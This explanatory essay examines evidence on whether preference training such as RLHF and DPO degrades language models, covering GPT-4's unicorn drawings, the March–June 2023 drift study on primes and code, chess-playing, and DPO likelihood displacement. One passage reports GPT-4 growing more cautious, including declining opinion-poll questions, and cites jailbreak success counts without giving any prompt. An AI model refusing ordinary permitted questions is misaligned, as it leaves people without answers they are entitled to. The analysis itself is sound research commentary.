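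GPT-4's unicorn was crude but recognizable. According to the *This American Life* episode *Greetings, People Of Earth*, the body was an oval, the legs were rectangles, and the horn was a tiny yellow triangle on the head. The researchers then deleted the horn from the code, turned the animal to face the other way and asked a fresh session of GPT-4 to add a horn, which it put on the head.

The blog post *GPT4 experiments* dates Bubeck's MIT talk about the research to 22 March 2023. In it, he said the model's unicorn drawings had become worse once OpenAI started training it for safety. Others turned this into a much broader claim. On the website Hacker Q&A, one commenter wrote that the researchers had found GPT-4 less competent the more OpenAI worked on aligning it. Another cited the unicorn as early evidence and suggested a mechanism: the model learns to sort requests into acceptable and unacceptable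 ones, and loses information about unrelated things by lumping them together.

The claim came with no score and no count of drawings. Showing a decline requires at least two drawings, one from before the safety training and one from after. On the radio in June, Bubeck and his colleague Ece Kamar described only the early drawing and didn't mention a decline.

One drawing from before the training and one from after would be far too few to show whether the training had an effect, because a language model samples its answers and can produce a good unicorn on one attempt and a bad one on the next. If it draws a good one half the time both before and after the training, someone who asks once at each stage has a one in four chance of seeing a good unicorn followed by a bad one. With ten drawings at each stage, chance would almost never produce a fall from nine good ones to two.

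Bubeck preferred tasks like this to ordinary benchmarks because GPT-4 may have seen the benchmarks during training, and he thought most of them were too easy for it. An original drawing avoids both problems but is hard to score. If a later version drew a plainer unicorn, a viewer couldn't tell whether it had lost knowledge of what unicorns look like or had learned to write shorter programs. The test with the missing horn would have been better for comparing versions, since it has a right answer that doesn't depend on how detailed the drawing is.

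The early model probably wasn't a base model either. In the same months, Peter Lee, the head of Microsoft Research, gave GPT-4 a puzzle about where two people would expect to find a cat. The reply ended with an invitation to ask follow-up questions. Base models rarely do this unless the prompt sets up a conversation. If OpenAI had already trained the early version as an assistant, the unicorn drawings compare two stages of post-training, and the later stage may have included supervised fine-tuning as well as preference training.

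In the podcast, Bubeck also named RLHF as one of several things that might reduce GPT-4's factual and reasoning errors, though he called them all small patches. OpenAI's exam comparison, which found no drop in the average score after RLHF, is far better evidence about GPT-4's reasoning than the unicorn drawings.

### From 98% to 2%

The prime-number result reached the general press within days. On 19 July 2023, Fortune reported in a headline that ChatGPT had gone from answering a simple maths problem correctly 98% of the time to 2% (Confino, 2023). Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* opened with the same result.

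In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Stanford and Berkeley researchers Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, which OpenAI still offered to developers. They asked each version to think step by step and say whether each of 500 numbers was prime. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 97.6% to 2.4%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 7.4% to 86.8%.

Many users already suspected that GPT-4 had become worse, and some believed OpenAI had weakened it to save money, which the company denied. A commenter on Slashdot's *Is ChatGPT Getting Worse?* (2023) blamed forgetting caused by continued fine-tuning. Few people who repeated the GPT-4 figures said much about GPT-3.5, which had improved almost as much as GPT-4 had declined over the same three months.

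In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) pointed out that all 500 numbers were prime, so a model could get a perfect score by answering "yes" every time.

To see how much this matters, suppose a model ignores the number and answers "prime" with probability $a$. If a fraction $s$ of the numbers in the test are prime, its expected accuracy is

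$$\text{accuracy}=s\,a+(1-s)(1-a)$$

When every number is prime, $s=1$ and the accuracy is $a$. A model that always answers "prime" scores 100%, and one that always answers "not prime" scores zero. When half the numbers are prime, the accuracy is 50% for both models and for every other value of $a$. An all-prime test therefore can't show whether a model has lost its skill or never had any and has only changed its default answer.

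Narayanan and Kapoor tested the same four versions on 500 composite (non-prime) numbers. Between March and June, GPT-4 went from almost always labeling them prime to almost always labeling them composite, while GPT-3.5 changed in the opposite direction. Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that all four versions were guessing and were equally bad at the task.

The written reasoning didn't change Narayanan and Kapoor's minds. For 19,997, the March GPT-4 correctly listed the primes up to 139 that it needed to try as divisors. It then wrote that none divided the number, without doing any of the divisions. The two admit that there is no clear distinction between performing such a check and pretending to, since a model might list the divisors one by one and reject each without showing a remainder.

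### What the revised paper found

Chen and colleagues revised their paper that October. They added 500 composite numbers to the test, removed any text that wasn't code from the programs the models had written, and rescored those programs. The table shows the results before and after these changes.

| Version | Primes only | Primes and composites | Code as written | Code without extra text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
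| GPT-4, March | 97.6% | 84.0% | 52% | 52% |
| GPT-4, June | 2.4% | 51.1% | 10% | 70% |
| GPT-3.5, March | 7.4% | 49.6% | 22% | 46% |
| GPT-3.5, June | 86.8% | 76.2% | 2% | 48% |

GPT-4 still got worse at identifying primes, but by 33 points instead of 95. Its June score was about what a coin toss would achieve, but its March score of 84.0% is harder to explain as guessing. If GPT-4 recognized 97.6% of the primes, as in the first version of the test, it must have recognized about 70% of the composites.

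Narayanan and Kapoor, who found that the March GPT-4 called almost every composite number prime, had removed all numbers with a factor below 30 to prevent shortcuts such as checking the last digit. The revised paper's composites included such numbers, so the two results don't necessarily conflict.

A model could have produced both results using only this shortcut, calling a number composite if its last digit is even or 5 and prime otherwise. It would get every large prime right. If the composites are spread evenly between 1,000 and 20,000, about 67% of them end in one of those digits, so the model would score about 84% on a test with equal numbers of primes and composites. It would get all of Narayanan and Kapoor's composites wrong. The match doesn't prove that GPT-4 worked this way, but a model can score 84% on such a test without doing any division.

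The choice of test can even reverse the ranking. Only about 11% of whole numbers between 1,000 and 20,000 are prime. On numbers drawn at random from that range, the March GPT-4 would score about 73% and the June version about 89%, because "not prime" is usually correct. The higher score would not show that GPT-4 had become better at mathematics.

The code results changed more. Chen and colleagues used 50 recent problems from the "easy" category of LeetCode, a website that checks programs automatically. LeetCode accepted 26 of GPT-4's programs in March but only five in June. The June version usually put its programs between sets of three quotation marks, a common way to display code in a chat window, and these marks stopped the code from running when they were submitted with it. After the researchers removed the extra text, LeetCode accepted 35 of the June programs.

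LeetCode ran each program in the original study against tests, so Narayanan and Kapoor weren't quite right to complain that the study hadn't evaluated whether the code was correct. But a correct program with quotation marks around it failed before it could pass any of the tests. The June version followed instructions less well, since it added these marks when the request had specified "the code only", but the programs it wrote were better.

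Formatting could also make the June version look much better than it was. Chen and colleagues tested both versions of GPT-4 in a program that searches Wikipedia to answer questions that need several facts. The score rose from 1.2% in March to 37.8% in June. In one example, the March version correctly found that two people were both Democrats, but the program returned an error because the answer wasn't in the layout it required. Quoted alone, the scores could wrongly suggest that GPT-4 had become thirty times better at multi-step questions in three months.

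### The missing steps

One change between March and June did affect reasoning. On the original prime-number test, GPT-4's average reply shrank from 821 characters to fewer than four. Told to think step by step, the March version wrote out a procedure, while the June version usually answered only "No".

This may not have mattered for the primes, because the steps contributed little to the answers. They did matter in a task in the revised paper, counting "happy" numbers. A number is happy if repeatedly replacing it with the sum of the squares of its digits eventually leads to 1. For example, 19 gives $1+81=82$, then $64+4=68$, then $36+64=100$ and finally 1. Chen and colleagues gave the models this task with and without an instruction to reason step by step.

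| Version | No instruction to reason | Told to reason step by step |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March | 27.0% | 83.6% |
| GPT-4, June | 32.0% | 35.2% |
| GPT-3.5, March | 32.2% | 30.6% |
| GPT-3.5, June | 27.6% | 48.2% |

The instruction raised GPT-4's accuracy by nearly 57 points in March but by 3 in June, when the model usually replied that there was exactly one happy number. Yet without the instruction, the June version did slightly better than the March one. The obvious explanation is that the June version had stopped working through the steps that made the earlier answers correct.

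This is the best evidence in the study that an update made GPT-4 reason worse. It also fits the idea that training can teach a model to skip steps without reducing its underlying ability. To confirm that, someone would have needed to get the June version to write out its steps, perhaps by showing it a solved example, and see whether its accuracy returned to 84%. In slides from October 2023, Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) reported that GPT-4 needed slightly different prompts to show its abilities after the update, but they gave no results for happy numbers.

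GPT-3.5 showed the reverse pattern. When asked in March whether 17,077 was prime, it replied "No", worked through the steps and correctly concluded that the number was prime. Chen and colleagues counted this as wrong because they scored the model's first answer. In June it reasoned before answering, and the instruction to think step by step began to help. OpenAI's changes, whatever they were, made GPT-3.5 better at using written reasoning and GPT-4 worse.

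The revised paper reports a smaller decline on questions from the US medical licensing exam, where GPT-4's accuracy fell from 86.6% to 82.4% and its replies again became much shorter. About 12% of its answers changed. Since the net loss was 4.2 points, at most about 8% went from right to wrong and at most 4% from wrong to right. In the example Chen and colleagues show, the June version again ignored the instruction to reason step by step.

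They attribute much of the overall pattern to GPT-4 following instructions less faithfully. Some of that evidence is also sensitive to strict scoring. When they asked for a yes or no in square brackets, GPT-4's success rate fell from 99.5% to 0.5%, because in June it persistently capitalized the answer. On three simple instructions for editing text, its success rate changed by only −2, +4 and −1 points. When they combined two of those instructions, however, it fell by as much as 24 points, which capitalization can't explain.

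### What changed between March and June

Safety training is an obvious possible explanation, because GPT-4 had also become more cautious. Chen and colleagues gave it 100 questions that an assistant isn't supposed to answer directly. It answered 21 in March and 5 in June. When they added a well-known jailbreak, a prompt meant to trick a model into ignoring its rules, the number fell from 78 to 31. GPT-4's response rate on 1,506 questions from public opinion polls also fell, from 97.6% to 22.1%, often because it replied that it had no personal opinions.

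GPT-3.5's behavior fits the same theory. It answered eight of the sensitive questions in June, up from two in March, and it got better at identifying primes. In both models, then, accuracy on primes fell as caution rose or rose as caution fell. But with only two models, this pattern would appear by chance one time in four if the two were unrelated. And GPT-4's programs improved even though it became more cautious.

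More importantly, the study didn't compare models before and after preference training. OpenAI had used RLHF on GPT-4 before releasing it, so both versions had already been through it. The update between them could have involved more RLHF, SFT on new examples, a deliberate effort to make replies shorter, or all of these. Narayanan and Kapoor suggested that one version might have been fine-tuned on more prime numbers and the other on more composites. According to Slashdot, James Zou, one of the study's authors, told reporters that the models were black boxes and that the team didn't know how the networks or their training data had changed.

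OpenAI employees wrote in a statement of 20 July, quoted in a repost on the Genetic Literacy Project's website, that most metrics had improved but that performance might get worse on some tasks. They didn't explain which training had caused which change. In *Study claims ChatGPT is losing capability, but some experts aren't convinced*, Willison suspected that people were noticing more of GPT-4's flaws as the novelty wore off, and he thought the lack of release notes might be the most important issue.

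In their reply, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a model acquires its capabilities in pretraining and that fine-tuning mainly changes its behavior, so we should expect its capabilities to stay largely the same. That is a reasonable default, but it comes close to assuming that later training can't destroy an ability, which is the point in dispute. Their experiment with composite numbers is more convincing. It shows that the original prime-number test gave no evidence of a lost ability, though it doesn't rule out that GPT-4 had lost one.

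They also concede that the distinction is of little help to users. If a company's software depends on step-by-step answers, it will fail when the model stops writing the steps, even if a different prompt would bring them back.

### The model that could play chess

On 18 September 2023, OpenAI released a model called gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct. People soon discovered that it could play chess. Grant Slatton, in a widely shared post that *Debunking the Chessboard* quotes, estimated its strength at about 1800 Elo. Elo is the usual rating system for chess players, in which a player rated $R_A$ can expect to score

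$$E_A=\frac{1}{1+10^{(R_B-R_A)/400}}$$

points per game against a player rated $R_B$, with one point for a win and half a point for a draw. A player rated 1800 should therefore score about 0.91 points per game against one rated 1400. Slatton had earlier reported that ChatGPT running GPT-4 couldn't really play.

The computer scientist Carlini (2023) reports the same experience in *Playing chess with large language models*. GPT-4 couldn't finish a game against him without making a few illegal moves, whereas gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct beat him. He connected the latter to the chess website Lichess, where it made no illegal moves in at least a few thousand. If that means 3,000 moves, its true rate of illegal moves is probably below 0.1%, and it would finish at least 96% of 40-move games without one. A model that makes an illegal move 5% of the time would finish only about 13% of such games without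 one.

This looked to many people like proof that turning a model into a chatbot ruins it. GPT-4 was newer and better at almost everything else, but it lost badly to a cheaper model at chess, a game people associate with reasoning. Some on LessWrong attributed the difference to RLHF.

But OpenAI had trained gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct to follow instructions, as Carlini noted at the time, so it isn't a base model. We can't tell from the name whether OpenAI used RLHF, because it had previously sold one "instruct" model trained with SFT (text-davinci-002) and another trained with RLHF (text-davinci-003). If OpenAI used RLHF on gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, then RLHF doesn't always destroy the ability to play chess. If it used only SFT, the comparison with GPT-4 still can't isolate the effect of RLHF, because the two models also differ in their pretraining.

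A difference in chess data might explain the gap, but it doesn't easily explain GPT-4's weakness, because GPT-4 was trained on plenty of strong chess. OpenAI's researchers later wrote that its pretraining data included chess games, filtered to keep only those between players rated above 1800.

### How the question is asked

The two models also received the game in different forms. gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct is a completion model, so it continues the text it receives. Carlini gave it a game record in standard chess notation, which starts with the players' names and ratings and then lists the moves, and had it continue the record. A chat model receives the same moves inside a user's message and has to write a reply. Pretraining data contains many plain game records but far fewer conversations in which someone asks for the next move.

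In one experiment, Carlini took chess puzzles from real games and gave gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct either the actual moves or a legal but absurd sequence that led to the same position. It solved about half as many puzzles with the absurd sequence. The model and the positions were the same in both cases, so the whole difference came from the preceding text.

Carlini suggests that the strange moves may have disrupted the model's internal picture of the board, or may have made the game look like one between weak players, in which a weak move is likely to come next. The second explanation fits another of his tests. He began a game with the Bongcloud, a joke opening in which White moves the king out on the second move, and the model moved its own king out too, which is a terrible move but one that people are likely to play in such games.

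A model that plays like this is predicting the moves in a game rather than picking the ones most likely to win. If the opening moves alone can make it play badly, putting the game inside a conversation might do the same, even if preference training left its underlying chess ability intact. Small formatting details could also matter. When an opponent castled on the king's side, written "O-O", gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct replied "-O", which changed the move to castling on the queen's side. Carlini had left out a space, and adding it fixed the problem.

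In November 2024, the blogger Dynomight tested more than a dozen language models against Stockfish, a leading chess program, on its lowest setting, giving each model the same request. Hackaday's *Playing Chess Against LLMs And The Mystery Of Instruct Models* (2024) reports that gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct played competitively, while the other models did about as badly as expected. Dynomight considered four explanations: instruction tuning had destroyed the ability in the other models, gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct had been trained on more chess, its architecture was better suited to the game, or different types of training data compete.

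Dynomight then tried different prompts, examples and fine-tuning. In *OK, I can partly explain the LLM chess weirdness now*, Willison (2024) explains that the results pointed to the difference between completion and chat. Presenting the game as a conversation greatly reduced the quality of the moves. Willison reports that, with a lot of work on the prompt, Dynomight got GPT-4o, a newer OpenAI chat model, to play almost as well as gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct.

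A better prompt doesn't change a model's parameters, and a few lines of instructions aren't enough to teach anyone to play chess decently, so GPT-4o must already have had most of the ability it showed. Anyone who had tested it only with the simple request would have concluded that it could barely play.

Fine-tuning is weaker evidence because it changes the model's parameters and may teach it something new. A reply on the forum page *Rauno's Shortform* passes on a claim from Twitter that models trained with RLHF keep the ability to play chess well but can't use it because of how they receive and write the moves. According to the claim, a little fine-tuning brings the ability back. If a handful of games is enough, the model is more likely to be recovering an old skill than learning chess from scratch, but the reply gives no figures.

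Dynomight compared GPT-4o with an older model that OpenAI described as having abilities similar to those of the GPT-3 era. GPT-4o almost matched it, but may still have played much better before OpenAI trained it as an assistant. Measuring any loss would require games against GPT-4o's base model, which OpenAI hadn't made available to the public. The games also date from 2024, so they don't show how well later chat and reasoning models play.

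## Maths scores that fell and rose after direct preference optimization

Anyone can download an open model, apply preference training and test it before and after, whereas nobody outside OpenAI can compare GPT-4o's chess with that of its base model. Direct preference optimization (DPO) is popular for such experiments because it is simple to run. Maths scores after DPO have fallen sharply in one model and risen slightly in another, even with the same training data.

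*SimPO* (Meng, Xia and Chen, 2024) uses one recipe for this training, taken from an earlier open model, Zephyr. A base model first gets SFT on UltraChat-200k, a set of conversations, and then preference training on UltraFeedback, a set of paired answers to general requests. The paper compares DPO, seven other methods and its own variant, also called SimPO, mainly on benchmarks where a version of GPT-4 grades open-ended replies. On one of these, an SFT model made from Mistral-7B had a length-adjusted win rate of 8.4% against GPT-4 Turbo. DPO raised this to 15.1% and SimPO to 21.5%.

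A developer who picks a method by scores like these could easily miss a loss in mathematics. SimPO has no KL penalty to keep the model close to its starting point. Meng and colleagues found that the model stayed close anyway, which they credited to a low learning rate, varied preference data and the robustness of language models. But a small average divergence doesn't guarantee that the model keeps any particular skill.

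### One recipe, two models

Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Realignment of Language Models*, used the same two datasets on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B and tested both on GSM8K. (They are a different team from the Zhu and colleagues who studied calibration.) They froze the SFT model and used DPO to train only an added copy of its bottom layer. The combined system computes two scores for every possible next token, $s_{\mathrm{SFT}}$ without the trained layer and $s_{\mathrm{DPO}}$ with it, and turns a mixture of the two into probabilities:

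$$\mathrm{softmax}\big[(1-\lambda)\,s_{\mathrm{SFT}}+\lambda\,s_{\mathrm{DPO}}\big]$$

Setting $\lambda=0$ gives the SFT model and $\lambda=1$ gives the DPO model. Values above 1 exaggerate whatever DPO changed. The mixture approximates a model trained with $\beta/\lambda$ in place of $\beta$, so $\lambda=2$ roughly halves the strength of the constraint. The table shows GSM8K accuracy and the win rate on Arena-Hard, one of the chat benchmarks.

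| $\lambda$ | Llama, GSM8K | Qwen, GSM8K | Llama, Arena-Hard | Qwen, Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (SFT) | 57.01% | 82.22% | 3.6% | 8.3% |
| 0.5 | 60.05% | 77.75% | 14.0% | 30.5% |
| 1 (DPO as trained) | 60.65% | 72.71% | 24.4% | 45.1% |
| 1.5 | 57.92% | 68.99% | 29.8% | 50.8% |
| 2 | 54.74% | 65.50% | 34.3% | 50.3% |

The largest drop, Qwen's fall from 82.22% to 65.50%, is at a strength at which no model was trained. At the strength Zhu and colleagues used in training, Qwen lost 9.5 points and Llama gained 3.6. On GSM8K's 1,319 test problems, that is about 125 fewer correct answers for Qwen and about 48 more for Llama. Qwen's loss is far too large to be chance, while Llama's gain is of borderline statistical significance.

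The "before" score here comes from the SFT model that DPO started from, so the comparison is good evidence that preference training can lower a maths score by a lot. It is equally good evidence that this doesn't always happen, because Llama's score was no worse after the same procedure with the same data.

It's harder to tell what Qwen lost. Its accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, fell by only one point, from 71.39% to 70.37%, so its knowledge was mostly intact. GSM8K requires a written solution, from which a program extracts the final number, so a change in how Qwen wrote its answers could account for part of the drop. OpenAI's InstructGPT tests showed a similar difference between written and multiple-choice answers.

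In another test, the team did find a change in a model's behavior that looked like a loss of understanding. They gave the model a puzzle about five executives, their cars and their parking spaces, and it correctly worked out the secretary's name. They then asked it to list the car colors from last to first. Instead of using the puzzle, it listed popular car colors, starting with black. When they added "According to the above passage" to the question, it gave the right order.

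Zhu and colleagues attributed this to UltraFeedback, which contains only single-turn exchanges and so gives no practice at follow-up questions. Adding a round of SFT on multi-turn conversations before DPO greatly reduced the problem. GSM8K asks one question at a time, so this lack of practice can't directly explain Qwen's maths score.

Results also depend on the training settings. Zhu and colleagues tried several values of $\beta$ and the learning rate and kept the ones that performed best. When they trained all of Qwen's parameters with $\beta=0.005$, raising the learning rate tenfold cut the Arena-Hard win rate from 46.7% to 9.7%. A single run with badly chosen settings could therefore make DPO look much worse than it is on almost any task.

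### How the loss can fall while the good answer becomes less likely

One possible cause of the maths losses is likelihood displacement, in which DPO makes the chosen answer less likely. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) named this effect in *Unintentional Unalignment* and studied when it does harm.

To see how it works, take $\beta=0.1$ and a pair in which the chosen answer starts with a log-probability of $-20$ and the rejected one with $-22$. The model hasn't moved yet, so both log-ratios are zero and the DPO loss is $\ln 2$, or about 0.69. Suppose training then takes the chosen answer to $-25$ and the rejected one to $-40$. The log-ratios are now $-5$ and $-18$, and the loss is

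$$-\log\sigma\big(0.1\times[-5-(-18)]\big)=-\log\sigma(1.3)\approx 0.24$$

The loss has fallen by almost two thirds, yet the chosen answer is $e^5$, or about 148, times less likely than before, and the rejected answer is about 66 million times less likely. The loss would also be 0.24 if the chosen answer's log-probability had risen to $-19$ and the rejected one's had fallen to $-34$, so the loss does not favor this better outcome over the first.

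A small $\beta$ lets the model move much further from the reference model. The loss falls to 0.24 when the gap between the log-ratios is 13 if $\beta=0.1$, but the gap has to reach 260 for the same loss if $\beta=0.005$, the value Zhu and colleagues used for the Qwen model in the table.

*Rethinking DPO* (Cho, Oh and colleagues, 2025) explains why training can reduce the loss more easily by the destructive route of lowering the rejected answer's probability than by raising the chosen answer's. In one example, the chosen answer starts with a probability of 0.4 and the rejected one with 0.1. Doubling the first to 0.8 reduces the loss exactly as much as halving the second to 0.05, but it requires moving eight times as much probability. The chosen answer's probability can also rise only by a factor of 2.5 before it reaches 1, while the rejected answer's can be halved repeatedly, and each halving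 doubles the ratio between the two probabilities.

Cho and colleagues saw this happen in a real model. They trained a Qwen model with half a billion parameters on 1% of UltraFeedback for 100 passes, far more than usual, to make the pattern easy to see. DPO made both the preferred and the rejected answers less likely, and the rejected ones fell faster. The model must therefore have shifted probability to answers that were not in the data.

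DPO also doesn't ensure that the chosen answer becomes more likely than the rejected one. Meng and colleagues found that their DPO model gave the chosen answer the higher average log-probability per token in only about half of the pairs it had trained on. This can happen because DPO rewards improvement over the starting model. If two answers of equal length start with log-probabilities of $-30$ (chosen) and $-10$ (rejected), lowering the rejected one to $-20$ reduces the loss from 0.69 to 0.31, but the rejected answer is still $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, times more likely.

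### Where the probability goes

Displacement is harmless if the probability moves to another good answer. A maths problem has many correct solutions, so a model that switches from one to another gets the same score. Razin and colleagues call this kind of displacement benign. They call it catastrophic when the probability moves to much worse answers, such as ones that mean the opposite.

They looked for both kinds in about the simplest setting possible. The prompt contained a statement, and the model had to reply with one token to show whether it agreed. They first trained each model to give the preferred token, then ran DPO on a single prompt. The table shows the largest drop in the preferred token's probability, averaged over ten runs, and some of the tokens whose probability rose.

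| Model | Preference | Probability of the preferred token | Some tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | "No" over "Never" | 0.85 to 0.01 | "Yes" |
| Gemma-2B | "No" over "Never" | 0.65 to 0.44 | "yes", "Yeah" |
| Llama-3-8B | "Yes" over "No" | 0.99 to 0.03 | "yes" and other forms of "Yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | "Sure" over "Yes" | 0.98 to 0.39 | "Maybe", "No", "Never" |

The third row is harmless despite looking like the worst result, because the model still agrees with the statement. In the other three, training pushed the models toward the opposite of what the data was meant to teach. Researchers had previously attributed displacement to limited model capacity, many training examples or tokens, or the SFT stage. None of these is necessary, since displacement also happened with one prompt, one token and, in further tests, no SFT.

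The reason is partly geometric. A language model stores a list of numbers for each token and scores the token by how well that list matches the model's current internal state. In a simplified version, the internal state is a single number, each token also has one number, and the token's score is the product of the two. Suppose "Never" has the number $-3$, "No" has $-2$ and "Yes" has $+2$. To widen the gap between "No" and "Never", DPO increases the internal state. An increase of one unit adds 2 to the score of "Yes", subtracts 2 from "No" and subtracts 3 from "Never". The score of "No" rises relative to "Never", but "Yes" gains on both.

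This can also make training have the opposite of its intended effect. When Razin and colleagues used DPO to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, its refusal rate on a standard test fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. The preferred answers were refusals, but training shifted probability from them toward answers that complied.

### Why maths solutions are especially exposed

The "No" and "Never" result suggests that similar answers make risky pairs, and a correct and an incorrect solution to a maths problem can be almost identical. Suppose two solutions begin with the same correct steps, $c$, after which one writes $12\times3=36$ and the other $12\times3=38$. The log-probability of each solution $y$ splits into two parts:

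$$\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\log\pi_\theta(c\mid x)+\log\pi_\theta(\text{rest of }y\mid x,c)$$

DPO subtracts one solution's log-ratio from the other's, so the part for the shared steps $c$ cancels. The loss therefore does nothing directly to keep those steps likely, although the model has to write them to reach the answer. If an update aimed at the 38 also makes those steps less likely, that doesn't increase the loss.

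The words after the mistake can cause trouble too. Both solutions may go on to say how many apples are left, and DPO trains the model to make those words more likely after 36 and less likely after 38. The model's internal state is nearly the same in both places, so changing the words' probability in one tends to change it the same way in the other. If the push against the rejected solution is stronger, the words become less likely in the correct solution as well. In *Smaug* (2024), the paper that proposed a modified loss called DPO-Positive, Pal and colleagues analyzed pairs that differ by only one token.

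Razin and colleagues turned the idea of similarity into a measurement, the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. Let $H^+$ be the sum of the model's internal states just before each token of the chosen answer, and $H^-$ the same sum for the rejected one. Then

$$\mathrm{CHES}=\langle H^+,H^-\rangle-\lVert H^+\rVert^2$$

where $\langle H^+,H^-\rangle$ is large when the two sums are long and point the same way. A higher score means more similar answers and a greater risk of displacement. If two solutions differ only in their last token, the model passes through the same states before every token, so $H^+=H^-$ and the score is zero. If the two sums have nothing in common, the first term is zero and the score is $-\lVert H^+\rVert^2$, far lower.

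Leaving out the pairs with high similarity scores prevented the drop in refusals, and it worked better than adding an SFT term to the training objective. In mathematics, however, this filtering could remove the most informative pairs, because two solutions that agree until one makes an arithmetic slip show exactly where the mistake is.

Displacement is still only a possible explanation for Qwen's drop in GSM8K score. UltraFeedback consists largely of general requests, so the two answers in a pair may share a topic but needn't share most of their steps. A direct test would measure the probability of correct GSM8K solutions before and after DPO and check whether the problems where that probability fell most were the ones Qwen began to get wrong.

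### Pairing correct solutions with incorrect ones

In *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization* (2024), Pang and colleagues change both the data and the loss to suit reasoning tasks. They pair a correct solution with an incorrect one, so the preference depends on which answer is right and a judge's taste in style doesn't matter. They also add a term that rewards the model for keeping the chosen solution likely. Cho and colleagues write the combined loss for one pair as

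$$\ell=\ell_{\mathrm{DPO}}-\alpha\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)$$

where $\alpha$ sets the weight of the new term, which is the ordinary SFT loss on the chosen solution. In the earlier example, the chosen answer went from $-20$ to $-25$. Whether the new term prevents this depends heavily on $\alpha$:

| $\alpha$ | Loss before | Loss after |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (plain DPO) | 0.69 | 0.24 |
| 0.01 | 0.89 | 0.49 |
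| 0.1 | 2.69 | 2.74 |
| 1 | 20.69 | 25.24 |

At a weight of 0.01, the change would still clearly lower the loss, so training would make it. At 0.1, the loss would stay almost the same, and at 1 it would rise too much for training to make the change. Cho and colleagues found a similar pattern when they plotted the loss for a different pair. Weights of 0.01 and 0.1 left DPO's problem in place, a weight of 1 fixed it, and a weight of 10 pulled the model far from its starting point.

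Adding the SFT term also turns the training largely into imitation of correct solutions. Early in training with $\beta=0.1$ and $\alpha=1$, this term pushes up the probability of the chosen solution about 20 times as hard as the DPO term does, and the ratio grows as the gap widens. If the model's maths improves, the cause could be the imitation, the comparison with wrong solutions, or both. Separating them requires a control model trained to imitate the same correct solutions without seeing the wrong ones.

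Pang and colleagues' method has the form of preference training because it learns from pairs of responses, but it judges those responses against known answers, as RLVR does, rather than by what people like. Even a clear gain from the comparisons would therefore show only that DPO is compatible with better mathematics, and would be weak evidence about the effect of training on human preferences.

Cho and colleagues compared several losses for training on correct and incorrect reasoning. They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B to imitate the chosen answers, then applied each loss to UltraInteract, a preference dataset for reasoning. On GSM8K, with four worked examples in the prompt, plain DPO scored 27.45% and DPO with the SFT term scored 26.91%. The gap is about seven problems, so the SFT term had no measurable effect. It may have added little because the model had already learned to imitate the chosen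 answers.

Their other two losses scored higher. DPO-Positive, Pal and colleagues' method, reached 29.04%. It adds a penalty only when the chosen answer becomes less likely than it was at the start. In the running example, a penalty weight of 5 would make the loss rise from 0.69 to 1.46, whereas plain DPO's loss falls to 0.24. Cho and colleagues object that the model can still offset the penalty by making the rejected answer even less likely. If the rejected answer's log-probability fell to $-65$ while the chosen answer's stayed at $-25$, the loss would return to 0.24.

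Their own method, Bounded DPO, scored 29.95%. It replaces the rejected answer's probability in the loss with the average of its current and starting values. That average can never fall below half the starting value, so eventually lowering the rejected answer's probability further barely reduces the loss, and training has to raise the chosen answer's probability instead. For a single pair, they prove that the chosen answer keeps at least half its starting probability as long as every training step reduces the loss.

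The gap between Bounded DPO and plain DPO is about 33 problems, from one run of each on a very small model, so it is suggestive at best. The comparison also has no score for the SFT model, so it ranks the losses without showing whether any of them raised or lowered the model's maths ability.

Step-DPO matches the comparison to the mistake more closely by comparing single steps of a solution and treating the shared earlier steps as part of the prompt. Training on data built for this purpose can still harm a model. *Thought-Transfer* (Chaudhari, Rathbun and colleagues, January 2026) applied ordinary DPO, using the Step-DPO dataset of 10,000 examples, to a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model that had already learned to reason at length. The model's score on MATH-500, a 500-problem version of MATH, fell from 63.8% to 61.8% after one pass through the data and to 51.2% after a second. Its score on graduate-level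 science questions fell from 32.0% to 30.3%.

This test was part of a security study, and the team had deliberately tampered with some of the model's earlier training data, so it isn't a clean test of DPO. They suspect that the solutions in the Step-DPO data conflicted with the way the model had learned to reason. Most of the drop came in the second pass, which fits that explanation but would also fit overtraining. Either way, training on correct and incorrect maths solutions doesn't guarantee better maths scores.

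### Twenty variants and a misleading margin

According to Yuan's summary, Li's *Do post-training algorithms actually differ?* (2026) compared 20 variants of DPO and found that none beat the original after correcting for the number of comparisons. This is a reason to doubt explanations that blame a bad result on the version of DPO used.

That allowance, called a Bonferroni correction, requires each variant to pass at a level of $0.05/20$, or 0.25%. Suppose all 20 variants were exactly as good as DPO, and each comparison had an independent 5% chance of wrongly declaring a winner. Without the correction, the chance of at least one false winner would be $1-0.95^{20}$, or 64%. A paper that tests its new method against DPO on one small model and finds a gain of two points hasn't come close to meeting the corrected threshold.

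Such a strict test can also miss small real improvements, so Li's result doesn't prove that all the variants are equivalent. Li also found that the ranking of post-training methods changed with model size, so results at half a billion parameters, like those of Cho and colleagues, are an unreliable guide to larger models.

Pollanen's *The viscosity of logic* (2026) concerns the margin, the quantity $\beta[h(y_w)-h(y_l)]$ that DPO tries to increase. Pollanen varied $\beta$ for a Llama model and compared the resulting margins with its performance on logic tasks. Yuan reports a correlation of $-0.91$, so the settings with larger margins tended to produce worse reasoning, even though a developer would naturally take a growing margin during training as a sign of progress.

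This resembles the steady fall in Qwen's GSM8K score as $\lambda$ increased. But a correlation can be negative even when a setting in the middle of the range improves the score. In Zhu and colleagues' table, the correlation between $\lambda$ and Llama's GSM8K score is about $-0.44$, although the DPO model at $\lambda=1$ scored higher than the SFT model. Changing $\beta$ also changes how far the model moves from its starting point, so the large margin may accompany the damage without causing it.

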